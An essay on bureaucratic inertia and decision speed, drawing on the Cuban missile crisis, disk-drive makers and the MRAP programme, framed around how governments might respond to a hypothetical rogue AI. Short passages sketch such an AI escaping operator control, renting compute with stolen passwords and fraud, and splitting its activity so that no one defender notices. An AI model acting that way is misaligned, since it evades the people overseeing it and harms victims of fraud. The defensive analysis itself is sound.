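# Bureaucratic Inertia and Decision Speed Against Fast-Moving Adversaries

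## Why large organizations act slowly

Bureaucratic inertia is the tendency of a large organization to keep doing what it already does, and to change course only once its rules, budgets and officials have adjusted to events. Decision speed is how fast such an organization gets from the first sign of a problem to an action that affects the problem. Sociologists, political scientists and military writers have studied both for decades, mostly in firms, armies and government agencies facing human rivals. Progress in artificial intelligence has added a possible non-human opponent, a rogue AI, which is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer or operator and against their interests.

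Incumbents, the established states, agencies and firms with large resources and recognized authority, would begin a contest with a rogue AI far ahead. They have money, data centres, police and courts. They also have sanctioned AI, the systems they have approved for their own use, which may be as capable as anything a rogue AI could bring. But they are not free to use all of this at once. An agency needs an appropriation to buy a tool, a security approval to install it and a legal basis to act with it, and each often requires several signatures. A rogue AI would need no one's permission. It would still need access, computing power and some way to stay hidden, which would cause delays, but it would have no required procedures to follow. The longer incumbents take to use their resources, the more of their head start they could lose.

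### Response time and the exposure window

A defender's response time has four parts. Detection lasts from the start of an attack until someone in the organization recognizes it. Decision lasts from then until the organization chooses a response. Authorization is the wait for permission from whoever has the legal power to grant it, and action lasts from the start of the response until it works. The parts overlap, since lawyers can start work while engineers are still debating the response, so their sum is roughly an upper limit on the total time.

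The attacker has a clock too, its time to effect: the interval between starting an attack and doing the first harm. Subtracting it gives the exposure window, the period in which the attack can succeed because the response is not yet in place:

exposure window = response time − attacker's time to effect (or zero, if the result is negative)

A slow defender has no exposure if its attacker is slower, but one that halves its response time may still respond far too late.

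Preparation shortens the window mostly by moving work to an earlier date. Suppose a defender with the invented figures below faces an attack that does harm after 2 days. Before the crisis, its officials can choose a response, install the tools and get approval that takes effect when certain conditions arise. This is the same work they would otherwise have to do during the attack.

| Step | Unprepared (days) | Prepared (days) |
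|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | 5 | 1 |
| Authorization | 15 | 0 |
| Action | 5 | 1 |
| **Response time** | **30** | **7** |
| **Exposure window** | **28** | **5** |

Such preparation helps only against attacks that somebody imagined beforehand, and an adaptive opponent will look for others. Each side has an adaptation cycle, the time it needs to change its method after the other side has countered it. Suppose the defender's cycle is 30 days and the attacker's is 5, and the attacker changes its method every 5 days without waiting to be blocked. The defender's counter to the original method arrives on day 30, 25 days after the attacker dropped that method. If the defender can work on only one counter at a time, after 180 days it has produced six counters, while the attacker has used thirty-six methods.

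An attacker that changes methods only when blocked can use each one for 30 days if the defender takes that long to respond, and then loses 5 days preparing another. Its attacks work 86% of the time. Halving the defender's cycle to 15 days lowers that only to 75%, while a 5-day cycle lowers it to 50% and a one-day cycle to about 17%. The large gains from speed therefore come only when the defender is already nearly as fast as the attacker, and trimming paperwork is unlikely to make it that fast.

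These calculations assume that every new method defeats every old countermeasure and takes no resources to develop, which is generous to the attacker. If a defender can remove something all the methods depend on, such as the stolen passwords or the computers the attacker uses, the number of methods doesn't matter.

### Structural inertia

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed an explanation for organizational slowness that doesn't depend on officials being lazy or foolish. They argued that people want formal organizations to be reliable and accountable. A reliable organization delivers what it promised, on time and at the promised quality. An accountable one can document how it used its resources and which rules led to a given outcome. Clients and investors may value both qualities more than efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and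 Momentum*, give the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle and on 12 June 1961 provided an extra aircraft for a single traveller.

An organization can be reliable and accountable only if it does tomorrow roughly what it does today. So it writes down its goals, standardizes its tasks and gives its people positions that they will later defend. These features make it dependable but hard to change, and it gets harder to change as it ages and grows. Organizations without these features fail more often, so the survivors are the stable, inert ones. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) formalizes this argument and proves, under its assumptions, that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time. Those assumptions fit government agencies awkwardly. Legislatures seldom let an agency die, so selection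 would have to work through budgets, mandates and careers. But a tax office probably faces stronger demands for accountability than an airline does.

In Hannan and Freeman's sense, an organization has high inertia when it reorganizes much more slowly than conditions around it change. An agency that overhauls itself every five years can keep up if its problems shift every twenty years, but the same agency would be badly inert if they began to shift every month.

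Their claim covers an organization's core: its stated goals, lines of authority, main technology, and the kinds of client it serves. Change at the edges, such as a merger with a similar firm, should be easier and mostly harmless. Core change is dangerous because the organization becomes less reliable while people abandon old routines and learn new ones, and this period lasts longer in a complicated organization. A reform that would eventually make a lagging incumbent faster may therefore first make it worse at its job.

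Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) tested this in *Resetting the Clock* by following 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. They estimated how the hazard of failure, the rate at which surviving newspapers close at a given moment, shifted after a newspaper changed itself. The hazard rose immediately after a change and then declined over time. A change also made another change of the same type more likely for a while, and its effects depended on the newspaper's age when it made the change.

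Other tests have given the theory less support. Kelly and Amburgey found no relation between changing strategy and surviving among American airlines between 1962 and 1985, a period that includes the deregulation of 1978. They also review earlier studies with mixed results. Among savings and loan associations in California, three kinds of core change were associated with a higher risk of failure and five made no difference. Among both voluntary organizations and day-care centres in Toronto, older organizations were more likely than younger ones to change their core, the opposite of what Hannan and Freeman expected. The safest conclusion seems to be that core change temporarily raises the risk of failure, though even this effect does not appear everywhere. That is a reason to avoid reorganizing during a crisis, but a much weaker reason to avoid reorganizing in general.

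### Routines in a crisis

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the political scientist Graham Allison described a government as a loose collection of organizations. He objected to treating it as one person who weighs the options and picks the best. In his organizational process model, each organization has its own piece of the problem and its own standard operating procedures, which are routines fixed in advance for a class of situations. Leaders can choose among these routines and adjust them slightly, but they cannot call for an unrehearsed one in the middle of a crisis.

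Allison thought the routines made sense because a suitable procedure does better, on average, than treating each case afresh across all the cases an organization handles. But an organization that follows the procedure responds to unusual cases slowly or in the wrong way.

Allison applied the model to the question of when Washington learned that Soviet missiles were in Cuba. On 12 September 1962 a CIA agent there saw the rear of a strategic missile on a road. Agents' reports passed through intermediaries and usually took nine to twelve days to arrive, and this one reached headquarters on 21 September. Two days earlier the heads of US intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union would not place offensive missiles in Cuba. By 4 October officials had enough hints to want a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, to fly over western Cuba, but the flight took another ten days to arrange. The State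 Department pressed for less risky alternatives, and the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should go. They settled on Air Force pilots in CIA aircraft, which the pilots then had to learn to fly. Allison thought the delay was almost inevitable because two organizations had a claim to the same job.

Historians have since corrected Allison on several points. Major Richard Heyser, not the pilot Allison named, flew the mission of 14 October, according to Kent (1972) in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. More importantly, Allison had attributed the lack of flights over western Cuba in September to a committee of intelligence officials who were nervous after China shot down a U-2. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, used declassified records to attribute it to more senior officials. On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser,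 and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, met the committee's members in Bundy's office. They replaced the one remaining flight across Cuba that month with four less risky ones, two over international waters and two that passed briefly over central and eastern Cuba. *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, a review in the CIA's own journal, gives the same account of the meeting.

The restriction caused even more delay because the CIA routinely called off flights when forecasters expected more than 25% cloud. It was hurricane season, so four flights took far longer than one. Recognizable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area, in western Cuba, by 17 or 18 September, but American analysts did not confirm that it was there until 15 October.

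Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and it took effect on 24 October, 37 days after the equipment arrived. Detection took 28 of those days, the deliberations that most histories focus on took a week, and authorization and action together took about two days. These four stages were not fully separate, because much of the detection time was spent waiting for permission to look.

Holland's evidence weakens Allison's model but does not refute it. Senior politicians made a deliberate choice, for reasons that were clear to them, and a cloud rule written for other purposes prolonged its effects. Procedure still explains some things well. According to Heitchue (2022), standard practice led Soviet crews to leave their sites in plain view of a spy plane they were well aware of.

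Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, also raise the logical objection that Allison moved too easily from simple rules to simple, predictable behaviour. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet nobody will ever exhaust the game. Even one short rule can produce irregular behaviour. If you start with 0.4 and keep replacing each number *x* with 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*), you get 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and so on, without the sequence ever settling. They add that by dividing the work, an organization can take in more than any one member could. A fire brigade is fast because it has routines, so having them does not in itself make an organization slow. Delays arise when no routine fits the case, or when two organizations each have one that does.

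### Boyd's loop

The best-known argument for speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who developed it in briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described combat as a repeating loop of four steps. A fighter observes what is happening, orients (interprets it in the light of training, experience and expectations), decides, and acts, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. The side that completes the loop faster acts a second time before its opponent has answered the first move. The opponent's answer then fits a situation that no longer exists, and after enough rounds it can no longer make sense of the fight. The same thing happened more slowly in the earlier example, where the counter arrived 25 days late.

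Boyd's loop has no authorization step. A pilot in a dogfight already has permission to shoot, but a ministry often needs approval before it can act, and people who apply the loop to ministries can easily miss this difference.

The evidence that the faster loop wins is thin. Boyd left slides and a short essay but no systematic test. His favourite case was the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots did well against the MiG-15, which could out-climb their aircraft. He credited the F-86's wide canopy and powered controls, which let a pilot see more and switch manoeuvres sooner. But many of the Americans were veterans of the Second World War, while many of the Chinese and North Korean pilots had little training, so the aircraft may explain less of the American success than he thought. Later research has also put the ratio of American victories to losses well below the claimed ten to one or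 so. His wider historical examples are mostly of quick armies that won, but a fair test would also have to count cases like Germany, which moved far faster than the Soviet Union in 1941 and still lost the war.

The Cuban missile crisis also fits Boyd's theory poorly. On the morning of 24 October, Kennedy's advisers believed that two Soviet ships were within a few miles of the blockade line and that a confrontation was imminent. Dobbs (2008), in *One Minute To Midnight*, plotted the ships' positions and found that they were more than 500 nautical miles away, heading home. They had been ordered to turn back at about 3 a.m. Washington time the previous day, but word reached the US Navy's plotting room nearly 32 hours later. The second edition of *Essence of Decision*, published in 1999, still described the ships as turning at the last moment. By Boyd's reasoning, the Americans were too far behind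 events to prevail, yet the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. One crisis proves little, but here a large advantage in ships and aircraft close to home seems to have made up for badly outdated information.

Boyd put more weight on orientation than on speed. An organization that goes through the OODA loop quickly with a wrong idea of what is happening only makes mistakes sooner. I suspect his admirers in business and government have often focused on speed because it is easier than orientation.

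### What delay buys

Reviews exist because first judgements are often wrong. Suppose an agency gets 100 alarms a year and 5 of them are real attacks. If it shuts down the suspect system at every alarm, it stops the 5 attacks at once but also shuts down 95 harmless systems. A one-day review that clears 90 of those systems lets the 5 attacks run for a day each. The review is worth having as long as a day of attack does less harm than 18 wrongful shutdowns. Most threats meet that condition easily, but a growing threat may not. If the daily damage doubles each day, a five-day review allows 31 times as much damage as a one-day review. The case for slow procedure is therefore weakest against growing threats, such as a rogue AI that could copy itself.

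The week of deliberation in October 1962 probably mattered a great deal. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favored an air strike on the missile sites. He said afterwards that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to decide in the first day. According to Dobbs, American analysts had seriously underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and had failed to identify the bunkers holding the nuclear warheads. The extra days kept anyone from bombing on the basis of those errors, though they did not correct them. Civilian experts did catch another mistake. The Air Force had ruled out a small, precise strike because it classed the missiles as mobile, but the experts found that moving and reassembling one took six days.

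Speed also causes trouble when one part of an operation moves faster than another. The United States told Moscow on 24 October that its navy would use practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Nobody passed the message to the submarines, which carried nuclear torpedoes. Their crews heard explosions around them and did not know these were signals.

Requiring approval also guards against abuse. Before the meeting of 10 September, Bundy sent the reconnaissance committee three questions, the last of which was whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. The committee's members found this insulting, but the question was not absurd. Only weeks before, John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had suggested that the United States stage a fake attack on its own base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. A president who let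 the intelligence services fly wherever they liked would have found the missiles sooner, but he would also have given the power to start a war to people he did not trust with it. Rules that require a person to approve each use of a weapon are based on the same worry.

In a 1926 Supreme Court dissent, Louis Brandeis wrote that the framers of the U.S. Constitution had separated the powers of government to prevent arbitrary rule, not to promote efficiency. When officials must ask a court, a legislature or a superior before acting, they leave a record of the request that others can later hold them to.

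Slow procedure does not always deliver this, however. Nobody wrote down the restriction on the U-2 flights. As Holland reconstructs it, the committee stopped proposing flights over western Cuba because it had gathered that senior officials would refuse them, so the president could truthfully say that he had approved every request that reached him. When McCone objected on 4 October, with a map showing how much of the island no one had photographed for a month, the officials present argued over whether anybody had restricted the flights at all.

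## Incumbent firms overtaken by new entrants

Business offers many more cases of slow incumbents than diplomacy does, and they are easier to judge because the sales a firm loses by responding late can be counted. The best-known account comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied the makers of hard disk drives. Seventeen firms, all fairly large, made these drives in 1976. By 1995, all except IBM's drive operation had failed or been acquired. Another 129 firms had entered the industry by then, and 109 of those had also failed.

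### Disk drives and their best customers

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, collected the specifications of every disk drive that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994. He found that established firms were always the first to develop technologies that gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, even when the work was hard. IBM and four other pioneers, for example, each spent more than eight years and $50 million developing thin-film disks, which hold data more densely. Christensen called such changes sustaining innovations. The finding led him to reject his initial hypothesis that technology had moved too fast for the leaders.

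The leaders lost their positions to disruptive innovations. A disruptive product is worse by the measures existing customers use, but it has other qualities that a different, usually smaller, group of buyers will pay for. Here, the disruptive products were smaller drives that entrants built mostly from off-the-shelf parts. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte. A new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte and took more than five times as long to find data. Makers of minicomputers, the desk-side office machines of the day, had no use for it. But the smaller drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the first desktop computers.

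| Disk size | First important buyers | First makers | Response of established firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch, 1978–80 | Minicomputer makers | Shugart, Micropolis, Priam, Quantum | Two-thirds of 14-inch makers never made one; the rest were about two years late |
| 5.25-inch, 1980 | Desktop computer makers | Seagate | Half of 8-inch makers had none by 1985 |
| 3.5-inch, 1984 | Portable computer makers | Rodime, then Conner | 65% of 5.25-inch makers had none by 1988 |
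| 2.5-inch, 1989 | Notebook computer makers | Prairietek | Conner, by then established, had 95% of the market by the end of 1990 |
| 1.8-inch, 1992 | Makers of portable heart monitors | Several entrants | Entrants still had 98% of sales in 1995 |

The capacity of the small 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year, while the capacity that minicomputer buyers wanted grew by about 25%. At those rates, a 10-megabyte drive would catch up with a 60-megabyte requirement in about 10 years (10 × 1.5ⁿ = 60 × 1.25ⁿ, where *n* is the number of years). Buyers with modest needs could switch sooner, but an established firm that followed the trend still had years to respond.

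Early in 1985, Seagate, which had pioneered the 5.25-inch drive, showed working 3.5-inch prototypes to IBM and other makers of desktop computers. This was two years before Conner Peripherals, the entrant that made the format a success, shipped anything. The computer makers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, and the prototypes offered 20 at a higher cost per megabyte. The project's manager cut the sales forecast, and executives then cancelled the drive because they expected the same engineering effort to bring in more revenue from 5.25-inch products. Seagate shipped 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, by which time the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth.

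Seagate's own engineers had built the smaller drive, and almost all of the three-year delay came at the decision stage. Its managers were right that desktop makers, their existing customers, did not want the product. Christensen describes such firms as captives of their customers, who pull investment towards higher performance and higher margins. Selling to laptop makers would also have meant serving a new kind of client, which Hannan and Freeman counted as a core change in their theory of structural inertia.

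### When familiar parts fit together differently

Kasper Instruments failed in another way, by getting a new product to market before its rival without understanding what it had made. Kasper built photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) used this industry to study what they called architectural innovations, which change how a product's parts work together but not the basic idea behind each part. For example, a maker of large ceiling fans that starts making portable ones still needs a blade, a motor and a control system, but the parts affect one another in new ways.

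A firm that has made one design for years tends to organize itself around that design. A fan maker, for example, has a blade group and a motor group, which meet to discuss the points where blades and motors have caused trouble before. Its control designers learn to ask about the motor's torque and ignore what the motor is made of. These habits save a great deal of time while the design is stable. After an architectural change, the groups keep meeting, but they may be discussing the wrong things, and they filter out as irrelevant the information they need to notice this.

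Henderson and Clark collected data on sales and development costs for every aligner project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Firms' shares of each generation's cumulative sales up to 1986 show that the leading firm lost its lead each time the architecture changed.

| Generation of aligner | Leading firm | Its share | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
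| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | none listed |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 21% |
| First stepper | GCA | 55% | 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon | 70% | 12% |

In a contact aligner, the mask touches the wafer during exposure, which can damage the mask. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them. Both machines have a mechanism for setting the gap. In a contact aligner, it separates the mask and wafer only during alignment, so its precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold the mask parallel to the wafer at exactly the right distance during exposure, and whether it can do so depends on how it interacts with the rest of the machine.

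Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners, and in 1973 it sold the first one that could also work in proximity mode. It had only slightly modified the old mechanism, and customers rarely used the new mode. When they complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed errors in wafer processing, which had been the main source of trouble with its contact machines. Later a Kasper team examined Canon's much better aligner and concluded that it was a copy of Kasper's. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA also initially judged Nikon's stepper to be a copy.

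Kasper was already early, so faster approval would not have helped it. Its trouble was closer to what Boyd called orientation. Kasper also struggled with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and rapid changes of top management, so the misunderstanding was only one cause of its decline. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation. Their study therefore shows how the problem can arise, but is little evidence of how often it does.

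### Objections to Christensen

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore made the most widely read attack on Christensen's evidence in *The Disruption Machine*, an essay for *The New Yorker* (Lepore, 2014). She called his book a set of "handpicked case studies" (reprinted in e-Literate) and pointed out that Seagate, his main example of a disrupted firm, was still a leading drive maker (Slate, 2014). Michael Raynor, who wrote a later book with Christensen, replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that critics like her wanted to discredit the theory rather than correct it. Christensen complained in a June 2014 interview that people had twisted the word "disruption" to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He had replied to earlier statistical critics that their measures were too blunt and that close study of cases supported him.

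Lepore's point about Seagate is a good one, and Christensen's own chapter supports it. He names IBM, Seagate and Quantum as the large firms that led the move to a later kind of recording head, although Seagate had been late with the 3.5-inch drive and Quantum had failed to become a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives. Seagate lost its lead for a time because it was slow, but it was rich enough to recover.

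In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took up the challenge to look at cases closely. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, they asked experts about 77 examples from Christensen's books. They checked four conditions, with results that Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) tallies as follows:

- Incumbents were steadily improving their products: 53 of 77.
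- The improvements went beyond what customers needed: 17.
- Incumbents could have responded but did not: 47.
- Incumbents floundered as a result: 48.

Only seven cases met all four conditions. The second condition excluded the most cases, leaving at most 17 by itself, but it matters least to a study of slow responses. The third and fourth matter more. In 30 cases the experts doubted that the incumbent could have responded at all, and in 29 it was not displaced, even though Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases to illustrate their theory. *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a follow-up in MIT Sloan Management Review, puts the number of experts at 79, or about one per case, so individual verdicts could easily be wrong. But the theory as Christensen stated it would hold only if many verdicts were wrong, and mostly in the same direction.

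Rules prevented some incumbents from responding. American law schools would have lost their accreditation if they had taught too many hours online, and regulation restricted price competition among US airlines until 1978. King and Baatartogtokh estimate that in at least 30% of the cases, newcomers tried so many business models that some were almost bound to beat the incumbents, though most failed. Christensen's theory has also produced bad forecasts. He and a colleague warned disk-drive makers against neglecting the 1.8-inch format, and when an executive at Conner disagreed, they told him he was making the mistake they had described. By 2015 manufacturers had stopped producing 1.8-inch drives, and the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch formats dominated.

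A further objection is that waiting may have been good business. All of an entrant's sales of a new drive add to its income, but some of an incumbent's replace sales of its old drive, which economists call cannibalization. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure this effect with data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998. According to the working paper of the same title (Igami, 2013), he first estimated how readily buyers swapped old drives for new ones, then each firm's expected profits, and then what it must have cost incumbents and entrants to introduce the new product, given when they did so. Finally, he simulated the industry with incumbents that ignored the harm to their existing sales.

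Igami estimated in 2017 that cannibalization can explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. He also found that incumbents could introduce the new disk drives more cheaply than entrants and had strong reasons to move first and keep rivals out. If so, much of what looks like bureaucratic slowness was reluctance to harm a profitable business, and quicker procedures would have done little to change that.

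The estimate assumes that firms foresaw how the industry would develop and chose the most profitable option, which describes Kasper poorly. Henderson (1993) had already used data on aligner makers in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* to warn that tests of economic incentives mislead if they leave out organizational effects. Igami partly meets this objection by letting costs differ between incumbents and entrants, but it would still be hard to identify in his model an incumbent that developed the right product and misunderstood it.

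### Incumbents that adapted

Fujifilm is usually cited as an incumbent that coped with digital photography, unlike Eastman Kodak, its rival in photographic film. It survived by applying its skills in chemistry and information technology to coatings, cosmetics and document processing. Its cameras barely recover their operating costs, and King and Baatartogtokh call it a myth that Fujifilm succeeded by moving quickly into digital cameras while Kodak hesitated. Fujifilm differed from Kodak in its willingness to make its money in other businesses. A government cannot do the same, because it cannot give up a duty such as defending its power grid and take on other work instead.

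Prairietek, an entrant, announced the first 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and took nearly all of a $30 million market. Conner, an incumbent, followed in early 1990, and Prairietek was bankrupt by late 1991. Conner had no special ability to move fast, but the laptop makers who already bought its 3.5-inch drives were also the leading makers of notebook computers, and they needed something smaller. Listening to its best customers therefore led Conner to the right product. Seagate had listened just as carefully five years earlier, and that led it to cancel its 3.5-inch drive. Large organizations can evidently move fast when the people who pay them ask for the new product. For a government agency, those people would be its legislature and ministers.

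### How far the comparison reaches

These contests took years and were governed by law, and the entrants had to win customers. About 84% of the firms that entered the disk-drive industry after 1976 failed within two decades, most of them without anyone using force against them. A hostile actor, like a thief, does not need to win customers or advertise. Kasper could examine Canon's machine, but a rogue AI would have strong reasons to hide its methods.

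A state, however, has legal powers against an adversary that Seagate did not have against Conner. It can seize servers, close bank accounts and order a data centre to shut down a customer's machines, so it may recover from a late start that would have ruined a firm. But it usually needs legal authority first, and waiting for that authority slows governments. Seagate's executives could approve a new drive without anyone's permission, so almost none of their three-year delay came from waiting for authorization.

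Cannibalization applies less well to agencies, which have no sales to lose by adopting a better tool, although their staff may fear for their budgets or jobs. Henderson and Clark's argument probably applies best, because an attack can also be a new arrangement of familiar parts. Suppose a rogue AI used stolen passwords to rent computers, paid for them through fraud and hired people online to run errands. A bank's fraud team, a cloud company's security staff and a local police force might each see one part, mistake it for an ordinary case and close the file, much as Kasper's engineers blamed wafer processing for the faults in their own machine.

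## Weak forces against strong states, and the roadside bombs of Iraq

Insurgents have often beaten states with far more soldiers and money. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) measured how often this happens, using wars since 1800 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He roughly estimated each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and called the war asymmetric if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. By this measure, the United States and its allies outmatched North Vietnam by about 53 to 1 in 1965.

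His 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers about 200 such wars. The weaker side won 28.5% of them, and its share rose in every half-century.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

The 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. If the book does the same, some of these victories are really draws. In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli instead measured whether a foreign power achieved military success in 66 wars against insurgents. They also found a decline, from 72% before 1946 to 48% afterwards, but that is still about half.

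### Why the weaker side wins

Arreguín-Toft thinks the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match. A side using a direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, for example by invading with tanks. A side using an indirect approach tries to wear down the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do when they ambush patrols and avoid battles, or as a stronger power does when it bombs cities. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the wars. When they took opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63%, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. Leaders of a strong state usually expect a quick victory over a small opponent. If it doesn't come, they have to escalate or look incompetent, and the public eventually loses patience.

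But this explains little of the trend. Opposite-approach wars made up 5.9% of the total in 1800–49 and 22.2% in 1950–98. At the win rates above, that change would have raised the weaker side's share of victories from about 26% to about 33%, but the share actually rose from 12% to 51%. Arreguín-Toft's percentages also imply that only about 22 of some 170 wars were of this kind, and that roughly 70% of the weaker sides' victories came in wars where both sides used the same approach. The difference in length is hard to interpret too, because a war will also last longer if the strong state is failing for some other reason.

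Mack (1975) offered an older explanation, unequal stakes, in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. Insurgents who lose will live under occupation, so for them the war is total. The foreign power risks much less because the insurgents cannot invade it, and the war competes with its government's other spending priorities. Even in 1968, less than a quarter of one percent of Americans were serving in Vietnam, and politics prevented the government from sending many more. The insurgents can therefore lose most of the battles, provided they survive and keep inflicting losses. The French army destroyed the rebels' organization in the Battle of Algiers, but France still gave up Algeria within four years. Arreguín-Toft objects that governments often treat distant wars as vital, and that unequal stakes cannot explain why weak sides win more often than they used to.

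Lyall and Wilson found the same decline in a 2009 study and mostly blame mechanization. Nineteenth-century armies moved on foot among local people and learned a lot about them. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and get their supplies from distant bases learn less, so they struggle to tell insurgents from bystanders, or to reward and punish the right people.

The speed of a state's decisions plays only a small part in these explanations. In Mack's and Arreguín-Toft's explanations, the length of the war matters most, so quick decisions help only if they end it before the public gives up. Lyall and Wilson describe a failure of detection, and an army that cannot identify its enemies gains little from faster permission to attack them. Slow adaptation does help explain why strong armies stick with an approach that isn't working. They buy weapons and train soldiers for one kind of war and cannot easily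 switch to another. After 1945, the Americans prepared for a war against the Soviet Union in Europe. North Vietnam adapted faster. After losing a series of pitched battles from 1965 on, its units began fighting so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft could not safely support them, and its leaders shifted resources into the guerrilla war.

### The bomb race in Iraq

American troops invaded Iraq in March 2003. By June, General John Abizaid, who commanded US forces in the region, was calling improvised bombs his "No. 1 threat" (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform*, 2009). By December the bombs were causing about half of American combat deaths. From the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008 they caused 50% to 80% of American deaths.

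Most American patrols drove Humvees, light vehicles with thin sides. The Army ordered more of an armoured version, and manufacturers raised production from 51 a month in August 2003 to 400 a month in September 2004. The Army also bought armour kits for its existing Humvees. Pentagon officials told Congress that kit production could not go any faster, so staff from the House Armed Services Committee visited manufacturers and suppliers and cleared the bottlenecks. Output rose from 35 kits a month to 600 in about seven months, and 7,000 kits arrived six months ahead of schedule. In September 2004, the Army still had only 5,330 of the 8,105 armoured Humvees it needed.

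As the armour spread, insurgents buried larger bombs in the roads to attack vehicles from below, where they were weakest. They also made more use of an armour-piercing bomb, which never accounted for more than about a tenth of the bombs in Iraq but caused 40% of bomb casualties. American forces fielded jammers to block the radio signals insurgents used to set off bombs from a distance, and the Marines alone had installed 6,635 by late 2008. Jammers don't work against bombs with other kinds of trigger. In October 2006, the Marines began attaching heavy rollers to vehicles to detonate bombs triggered by a vehicle's weight before the crew reached them.

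Lamb and colleagues note that all the main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, so from then on the insurgents were mostly changing the mix of a few known methods. That is easier to defend against than an endless supply of new methods, because old countermeasures keep some of their value and planners can guess what will come next.

The Pentagon's own anti-bomb unit began in September 2003 as a small Army team and quickly grew into the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, with hundreds of staff and more than $3 billion a year. Together with the armour, its work reduced the share of bombs that caused casualties from more than half early in the war to less than a tenth by the autumn of 2007. But insurgents can cancel a fivefold drop in effectiveness by planting five times as many bombs, and in Iraq they planted enough for American deaths to rise. The organization also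 preferred finding bombs and bomb-makers to protecting people from explosions. Some of its members were dismissive of commanders who wanted better armour, and it had no authority to buy vehicles.

### Two years for an armoured truck

A better vehicle already existed. South African engineers had developed it in the 1960s and 1970s because their army kept driving over mines, according to Small Wars Journal. The Americans called it a mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP. Its V-shaped hull directs a blast away from the people inside. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) estimates that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee. It also concludes that the Pentagon knew about both the threat and the vehicles before 2003.

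| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2003 | Commanders in Iraq begin asking for MRAPs |
| 17 February 2005 | Marine commanders send an urgent request for 1,169 |
| August 2005 | Marine Corps headquarters staff stop working on the request |
| May and July 2006 | Commanders ask again, through a different office, for 185 and then 1,000 |
| November 2006 | A joint programme for all the services begins |
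| 2 May 2007 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority |
| Autumn 2007 | MRAPs start to arrive in quantity |
| November 2008 | The programme has shipped 12,073 |

The request of February 2005 used a special route meant to be quicker than the Pentagon's ordinary procurement. Nobody ever rejected the request. In March, officers made the case for MRAPs to a board of generals, whose chairman, the second-in-command of the Marine Corps, liked the idea and ordered a study. The Inspector General's auditors found no evidence that anyone had done the study. A working group wrote a paper on the options, but when the auditors asked for it, the members produced three versions and could not recall which one they had sent.

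In June the Commandant, who heads the Marine Corps, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with the armoured model. Factories were already making it, and Congress had just provided money. The general in charge of Marine forces in the Pacific replied that they also needed MRAPs. The working group nonetheless seems to have treated the Humvee decision as the answer to the request. On 8 August it told the council in charge of approving purchases that others were developing a solution, and then stopped work. The Commandant told the auditors that he had never meant to rule out MRAPs. On 7 November 2006 an information technology specialist closed the request in the tracking system. Officials had settled an important matter without recording a decision, as they had with the U-2 flights over Cuba.

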